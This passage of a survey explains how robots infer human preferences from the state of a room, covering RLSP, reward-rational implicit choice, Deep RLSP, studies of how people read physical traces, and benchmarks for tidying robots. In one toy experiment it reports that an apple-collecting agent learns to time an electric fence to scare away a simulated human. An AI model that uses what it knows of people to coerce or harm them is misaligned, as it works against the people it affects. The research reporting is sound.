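The inference also depends on who or what caused the state. Suppose Alice has a cat that breaks the vase with probability 0.05 per step, whatever she wants. If the robot finds the vase intact after ten steps, the probability that Alice is careful is still 72 per cent, because the cat was equally likely to leave the vase intact whether she was careful or indifferent. If the robot finds the vase broken, the probability is 13 per cent without a cat and 37 per cent with one. A cleaner who quietly replaces broken vases would weaken the inference more,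 since an intact vase would then be no evidence about Alice. RLSP can account for cats and cleaners if the known dynamics include them. If the dynamics leave out a cause, such as dust settling on the vase, the robot may conclude that Alice put the dust there deliberately.

The robot also has to know what Alice could control. She had no realistic way of breaking the far-away vase, so the robot can't infer from the intact vase that she cares about it. The method is therefore least informative about things people have never had to look after, even if they depend on them. Shah and colleagues give atmospheric oxygen as a more serious example. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but RLSP would not infer this, because nobody put it there for that purpose and the air has stayed breathable in spite of human activity. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, but one that may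 become important for more capable AI systems.

Even when Alice clearly caused a state, the robot may confuse her means with her ends. In the battery environment, one battery was missing and the train was running. Alice may have wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, and the two are hard to tell apart from the observed state. RLSP put some weight on each. This did no harm in the test, because the only way to get rid of a battery was to put it in the train. In a house with a dustbin, a robot that believed Alice disliked batteries might throw them away. A demonstration could help if it showed Alice leaving the spare battery alone until the train was about to stop.

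The arrangement of objects in a home can also have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) models four kinds of reason for putting an object somewhere: spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense. Mugs beside a kettle could be there because the spot is convenient, because they have always been there or because they belong with the tea. All three explanations fit the current kitchen, but they lead to different advice about where to keep the mugs when Alice buys a coffee machine and puts it on the other side of the room.

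Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, give some idea of how much a single scene reveals about real people. They asked 72 people to arrange household objects in places such as a pantry or a fridge, six times each. They then removed some of the objects from an arrangement and tested how often various programs put them back where the person had placed them.

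| Program | What it sees of the person's arrangements | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| ConSOR | The present, partly filled scene | 37% |
| TidyBot-Random | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | The present scene and earlier arrangements | 53% |
| ContextSortLM | The present scene and earlier arrangements | 59% |

The comparison is rough, because ConSOR is also the only one of the four that doesn't use a large language model. When the shelves were already fairly full, ConSOR made about as few errors as TidyBot-Random. Still, the programs that saw several arrangements got the best results. One possible reason is that, in the data, the same person would put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. An observer who sees only one of those occasions can't tell a firm preference from a chance placement.

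### When the inferred reward conflicts with an instruction

Alice instructs the robot because she wants something to change, but the reward inferred from $s_0$ mostly favours leaving things as they are. If her room is messy, RLSP will not infer that she likes it tidy, even though she has just asked the robot to tidy it.

Adding the two rewards, with a weight $\lambda$ on the instructed one, resolves the conflict only if a single weight gives the right behavior in every part of it. Suppose the inferred reward has a penalty of 1 for moving each scattered object and 5 for breaking the vase. The instructed reward gives 1 for each object put away and 2 for the time saved by a shortcut that breaks the vase. The robot tidies if $\lambda$ is above 1 and spares the vase if $\lambda$ is below 2.5, so any weight between 1 and 2.5 works. If weaker evidence about the vase had made the inferred penalty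 only 1.5, the robot would spare it only for $\lambda$ below 0.75, and no weight would make the robot both tidy and spare the vase.

Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the instruction and letting RLSP adjust it using the observed state. They point out that this misdescribes the situation, although it looks more principled than adding two rewards. It implies that Alice's past behaviour probably served the same goal as her instruction, when she has most likely asked for something that the room does not yet provide. In their tests the two methods performed much the same, with slight evidence that adding the rewards was more robust.

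Shah and colleagues would prefer to split the inferred reward into Alice's task, such as reaching the black door, and the conditions she maintained, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then keep to the conditions and ignore the task. It can't tell the two apart from one state left by one person, so they suggest looking at environments shaped by several people with different tasks, where the conditions everyone respected would be easier to identify. The split would also address their doubt about the apple environment, where the robot took up a task nobody had given it. Alternatively, the robot could point out the conflict and ask Alice what she wants.

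### The state as an implicit choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a single state in a simpler way. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off, as noisy choices from a set of options. Each case needs a *choice set*, which lists what the person could have chosen, and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into trajectories so that a reward function can score it. When the evidence is the state of a room, the options are the states that Alice could have left behind. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each state $s$ to the pasts that end there, all equally weighted. Her probability of leaving $s$ is then

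$$P(s \mid R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s)}[R(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{s'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s')}[R(\xi)]\big)},$$

where $\xi$ is a past, $R(\xi)$ its total reward and $\beta$ the inverse temperature.

Jeon and colleagues describe this as almost the same as RLSP's formula. However, RLSP computes the probability of each past and adds up these probabilities, while the formula above averages the rewards of the pasts and then computes one probability for the state. This matters a great deal for the vase, because averaging doesn't account for how few of an indifferent person's pasts leave it intact. Suppose the only possible end states are an intact vase and a broken one. If Alice is indifferent, every past has the same reward, so the formula above gives each end state a probability of one half, no matter how long she was in the room. A careful Alice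 leaves the vase intact with a probability of at most 1, so if the robot starts from even odds, an intact vase can never make it more than 67 per cent sure that she is careful. With RLSP's sum, the robot is 99 per cent sure after 50 steps.

The limit also depends on how the analyst describes the room. If the vase can break in nine ways and each counts as a separate state, an indifferent Alice leaves it intact one time in ten, and the limit rises to 91 per cent. The Boltzmann formula had the same weakness in the example with a second "go to B" button.

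Treating the state as a choice is more natural when someone did choose it, as in Jeon and colleagues' example of shoes lined up at an entrance. The approach also puts different kinds of evidence into one form, so their likelihoods can be multiplied if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Suppose the robot is 72 per cent sure that Alice is careful after seeing the intact vase, and she then switches the robot off as it heads for the vase. If a careful person would do that 90 per cent of the time and an indifferent one 30 per cent, the robot should now be 89 per cent sure that she is careful.

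This inference requires the right choice set, but nobody observes which options Alice thought she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the robot's choice set is wrong. They define the choice set for an observed state as the states a person could have reached in $T$ steps, but they ran their experiments on demonstrations, where the options are easier to vary. In most of their randomly generated cases, the error did not affect the robot's performance. The worst results came when the robot's choice set and the person's each contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's. The robot could then conclude the opposite of the truth, because it assumed that the person had considered the best option and rejected it.

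A robot can easily make this mistake with Alice's vase. She may have walked around the vase for years only because it is too heavy for her to lift. A robot that assumes she could have moved it will infer that she likes it in the passage, and will put it back there if a visitor moves it into a corner.

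## Inference from states in larger settings

RLSP has to go through every state, which is impossible for a simulated robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Deep RLSP, a method by Lindner and colleagues, therefore samples possible pasts instead of summing over all of them. It also learns its own features, so nobody has to list them in advance.

### Simulating backwards

To simulate the future, a program alternates between a policy, which picks an action, and the dynamics, which give the next state. Deep RLSP simulates the past by alternating between reversed versions of the two. The *inverse policy* takes the state a person has just reached and predicts which action brought them there. The *inverse dynamics* take that state and that action and predict the state before. (BCO's inverse dynamics model solves an easier problem, because it knows both states and only has to fill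 in the action.)

The full procedure is:

1. Let the simulated robot move at random and record what happens. No human takes part.
2. Use this record to learn the features $\phi$ and the inverse dynamics.
3. Train a policy for the current reward weights $w$ by reinforcement learning, and train the inverse policy on the transitions it produces.
4. Simulate backwards from the observed state for $T$ steps, many times over.
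5. From the starting points reached in this way, simulate forwards for $T$ steps with the current policy.
6. Move the weights in the direction of the difference below, and return to step 3.

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The first term describes what the person must have done, and the second what someone with the current reward would do. If a feature appears more in the simulated pasts than in the behavior expected under the current reward, its weight goes up. Learning stops when the two terms agree. A simulator supplies the forward dynamics, so only the reversed ones have to be learned.

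In the two-room house, suppose the observer finds the person in B after two presses and doesn't know where they started. With a weight of zero on B, the person was equally likely to be in either room one step earlier, so a simulated past contains 1.5 steps in B on average, not counting the starting room. Someone who presses at random spends an average of one step there. The difference is 0.5, which matches the gradient from exact RLSP.

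As the weight rises, the two methods diverge. Someone who strongly prefers B was probably already there one step earlier, and exact RLSP accounts for this. But if the inverse dynamics are learned only from random practice, in which both rooms are equally common, the simulated pasts still contain an average of 1.5 steps in B. The weight stops rising at 1.10, where the forward simulation also gives 1.5. If the observer assumes twenty presses instead of two, the weight stops at 0.10. Exact RLSP, with its prior, gave 0.40 in both cases.

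The house is hard because the state after a button press contains no information about the previous room. A robot's position and speed after a movement nearly determine where it was a moment before, so its recent past is much easier to reconstruct. However, a model trained on random movements may be inaccurate when the robot gallops at full speed.

### Why the features come first

The features of a reward can't be learned from a single state alone. If a neural network were trained to find features that make the observed state as probable as possible, it could learn one feature that equals 1 in exactly that state and 0 everywhere else, and give it a huge weight. The resulting reward would explain the observation perfectly but be useless for anything else. It would imply that Alice wanted her room exactly as the robot found it, including the dust, and it would rank all other states equally.

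Lindner and colleagues avoid this by fixing the features beforehand. They train a variational autoencoder on the record of random movement. This neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The drawback is that the features reflect whatever varies during the random movement, so if the robot never touches a vase, there may be no feature for whether the vase is broken.

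### Running, hopping and balancing

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, they first trained a policy on the usual reward, then sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from it. They gave Deep RLSP only these states from which to infer the task. They repeated each test with three random seeds and scored the learned policies on the usual reward, which they had withheld from the method.

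The two main test robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, learned to move forward, though not as well as policies trained on the reward itself. An earlier method that learns from people's choices between video clips needed 750 choices to make the cheetah run. GAIL, which received the actions as well as the states, learned a good policy only for the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart.

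A second group of tests used behaviours that are hard to describe with a reward function. DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct skills without any reward, produced these behaviours. In one, the cheetah balances on its front leg. From a single state of the balancing, Deep RLSP learned a rough version in which the head sometimes touches the ground. With no true reward to score against, Lindner and colleagues judged the result by watching videos.

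### Averaging the observed features

They also tried a much simpler method, which doesn't reconstruct the past at all. It averages the features of the observed states and uses the result as the reward weights, so the robot earns more the more strongly a state shows those features. From one observed state, the two methods scored as follows:

| Task | Deep RLSP | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running backwards | about 5,700 | about 12,400 |
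| Balancing the pole | 303 | 6 |

For running backwards, simulating the past more than halved the score. In the pole-balancing task, where keeping the pole upright for a whole episode earns 1,000, averaging failed almost immediately. Deep RLSP's score of 303 is not strong either. It is an average over three runs, so one run may have nearly solved the task while the other two failed. Averaging also failed to imitate the skills.

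A likely explanation for the cheetah result is that the usual reward, which is hidden from the learner, increases with speed, so exceeding the observed speed scores higher than matching it. Suppose the only feature is backward speed and the observed state has a speed of 5. Averaging gives speed a positive weight, so the robot runs as fast as it can. Deep RLSP is designed to reproduce the speed of 5. It compares the simulated past with the current policy and lowers the weight on speed if the policy runs at 8.

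In balancing, no direction is safe to overshoot in, because the pole has to stay near upright and strongly rewarding more of any feature is likely to topple it. Comparing the simulated past with the current policy's behaviour provides a correction that averaging lacks. If the current policy lets the pole fall to the left, the forward simulations contain more leftward tilt than the backward ones, and the reward weights shift against leftward tilt.

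Nearly everything about a running cheetah's posture results from its running, but much of what is in a living room has nothing to do with what its owner wants. The cheetah result therefore doesn't show that a robot can ignore history when it looks at somebody's living room. History matters when the robot has to separate what someone brought about from what would have happened anyway. If Alice's vase is intact and her shelves are dusty, averaging gives both the same reward. Now suppose the robot simulates ten steps near the vase, with an indifferent person who breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step. The vase is intact for 10 steps in the simulated pasts and for only about 5.9 in the forward simulations, so its weight goes up. The dust settles on the same schedule in both, so its weight stays at zero.

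The robots' "single state" also contains more than a photograph would, because MuJoCo states include velocities as well as positions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier. A position with a velocity is close to two consecutive frames of a state sequence, so one state shows which way the cheetah is running, whereas nothing comparable is visible in a tidy kitchen.

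In all these tests, the "human" who produced the state and the "robot" who learned from it had the same body, so the robot could use the inferred policy directly. The reward never had to transfer to a different body or a changed environment, where an incorrect reward would do the most damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the method could also learn constraints such as not breaking vases, but they concentrated on imitation in this project. They think their simple learned models are unlikely to be good enough for much larger environments or real robots, and hope that progress in learning models of the world will help.

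### Preferences inside a trained agent

An agent trained for some other purpose may already have learned to recognise what the people around it want. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tested this in a small grid world. An agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the human away, but the fence reduces its reward at every step. The best strategy is to switch it on just before the human gets angry, so the agent has to recognise when that is about to happen.

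Wichers then trained small classifiers on only 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was content. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen moment of contentment above a randomly chosen moment of discontent, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| The trained agent's internal activations | 0.93 |
| The most informative single activation | 0.88 |
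| The image of the environment | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples | 0.79 |
| An autoencoder's compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The fourth row is the important control, since an agent with no reason to care about the human's mood developed activations no more useful than the raw image. The autoencoder's low score is a reason for caution about Deep RLSP, which gets its features from a network of the same general kind. Wichers's autoencoder could rebuild the image well enough for someone to count the apples, but its features were a poor guide to the human's mood.

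The agent computes its activations from the image, so they can't contain anything that the image lacks, but they make the relevant information easier to extract from a few labels. Someone has to label when the human is content, which provides evidence that RLSP doesn't have. The classifier models only the present moment, not the past. Wichers proposes using such a classifier as a new reward for the agent but leaves this for future work. The experiment covers one grid world and a human who follows a simple rule. The agent uses what it has learned about the human to time an electric shock.

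### How people read physical traces

People make inferences like RLSP's in everyday life. Someone who finds an elaborate house of cards on a table knows not to knock it over, because somebody must have worked hard on it. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, tested whether people make such inferences by reconstructing what happened. In their first experiment, 40 people saw 23 plans of a room on a 7 by 7 grid. Each plan showed up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door the person who left the crumbs had come through and which corner that person was heading for.

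The study's model does represent the past. For each combination of door and goal, it sums over the possible paths, weighting each by how likely an efficient walker is to take it and how likely it is to leave the crumbs where they are. This requires assumptions about how people pursue goals and how actions leave traces. RLSP also needs both, but it estimates reward weights, whereas the observer in this study only chooses among three listed goals.

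The model's answers correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgements. Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared this with a regression that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal and door. Its predictions correlated at only 0.49 with the judgements, although it had been fitted to participants' answers in the other rooms. In this task, surface features explain much less of what people conclude than a model of how the scene came about.

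Other experiments tested the idea in different ways:

- A further 160 people also saw which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. The correlation with the model was 0.91.
- Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals of these paths matched the first group's judgements with a correlation of 0.89, so people who draw the past and people who only state a goal seem to rely on similar reconstructions.
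- A last group saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The correlation fell to 0.76, with a wide margin of error, against 0.19 for surface features.

The instructions helped the model by telling participants that the person had gone directly to one of the three goals, which the model also assumes. In a real room, an observer isn't given a list of goals or told that somebody has been there. As in Chandra and colleagues' tests, agreement between people and a model doesn't show that either is right.

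Still, the ability isn't trivial. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but don't infer from fresh tracks that a python is in a nearby bush. They suggest the difficulty may lie in combining knowledge of how animals behave with knowledge of the physical traces this behavior leaves. *What happened here?* reports evidence that children can even use a conspicuous lack of traces to infer what somebody did. An intact vase in a busy passage is evidence of this kind.

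Researchers have studied similar problems in simulated homes. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues (2024) gave people visual and audio evidence and asked them to infer what had happened. A model that simulates possible events captured the pattern of their answers well. GPT-4 was nearly as accurate overall, but it made its errors on quite different cases from the people. In *MARPLE*, a harder household benchmark by Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), people did better than both GPT-4 and standard methods that simulate the past. GPT-4 had trouble keeping track of changes in the environment. That result is weak evidence about language models in late 2026, but the weakness of the simulation methods is relevant to Deep RLSP, which also depends on sampling good histories.

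### Robots that learn to tidy

In most research on household robots, the robot learns from how objects are arranged without inferring how they got there. For example, a robot that puts away groceries can learn from how someone has arranged their shelves. This works to the extent that the person arranged them deliberately.

The robot does need to learn about the individual. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* reports a 63-person study in which two people's arrangements of the same objects had an average overlap of 0.27. Overlap is the number of placements two people shared divided by the number of distinct placements made by either. At that average, two people arranging ten objects would put about four in the same place. Kitchens had more overlap than living rooms (0.33 against 0.22), probably because a stove or sink limits where things can sensibly go.

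That study comes closest to writing down a reward for arrangements. It scores each arrangement on spatial fit, habit, semantic grouping and common sense, then sums the scores using weights specific to each person. The weights come from a questionnaire and are not inferred from the room or from a modelled past. For four participants chosen to represent different priorities, a planner using their weights put between 40 and 90 per cent of objects where the person had put them. It did worst for a participant who weighted all four criteria equally, which gave it little basis for choosing between placements.

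Ramachandruni and Chernova's best program, ContextSortLM, also models only arrangements, not how they came about, so it is sensitive to accidents. If a coffee mug once ended up in the fridge by chance, the program may treat the fridge as a proper place for mugs. A model of how arrangements come about could include the possibility that somebody was distracted while putting the milk away and left the mug there too.

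Its accuracy of 59 per cent may understate its usefulness, because the test counts a placement as correct only if it matches the person's own choice. When 108 raters compared arrangements by four programs, they mostly accepted reasonable variations, and few of the differences in ranking were statistically significant. For a tidying robot, several rewards that favour different shelves may be equally good.

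*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) raised accuracy on the same data to 61 per cent. Its system, APOLLO, trains a small model for each person and room on five earlier arrangements. It calls a large language model only when the small model's two best options are nearly tied, which happened for 23 per cent of objects. The small model alone reached 59 per cent, the same as ContextSortLM. The language model in this comparison was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how well a current one would do.

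They also built a harder benchmark with whole rooms, where it is sometimes right to leave an object unplaced. On this benchmark, ContextSortLM and APOLLO's fallback both ran on an open Llama model.

| Program | Correct when the object has a place | Correct when it should stay unplaced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
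| APOLLO | 25% | 47% | 39% |

No program was good at both deciding where things go and deciding what to leave alone, which are evidently different skills. In some tests, Collin and Ayub also put one of five visible objects, or two of ten, in the wrong place. This lowered APOLLO's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. APOLLO may be robust to such mistakes, or it may rely so much on the earlier arrangements that the current room has little effect on its choices.

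APOLLO, like ContextSortLM, models arrangements but not the events that produced them. The new benchmark uses a language model to simulate ten types of householder, such as one who likes everything on display and one who keeps things within easy reach. Collin and Ayub caution that this is no substitute for tests with real users.

The tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tests for robots from October, leaves the robot nothing to infer. A "household memory" specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste, and the robot must leave correctly placed objects undisturbed, so it needs no model of the past or of the person's taste in arrangements. This is sensible for things people can list, but it doesn't cover things they don't think to mention, which is why Alice's vase was at risk.
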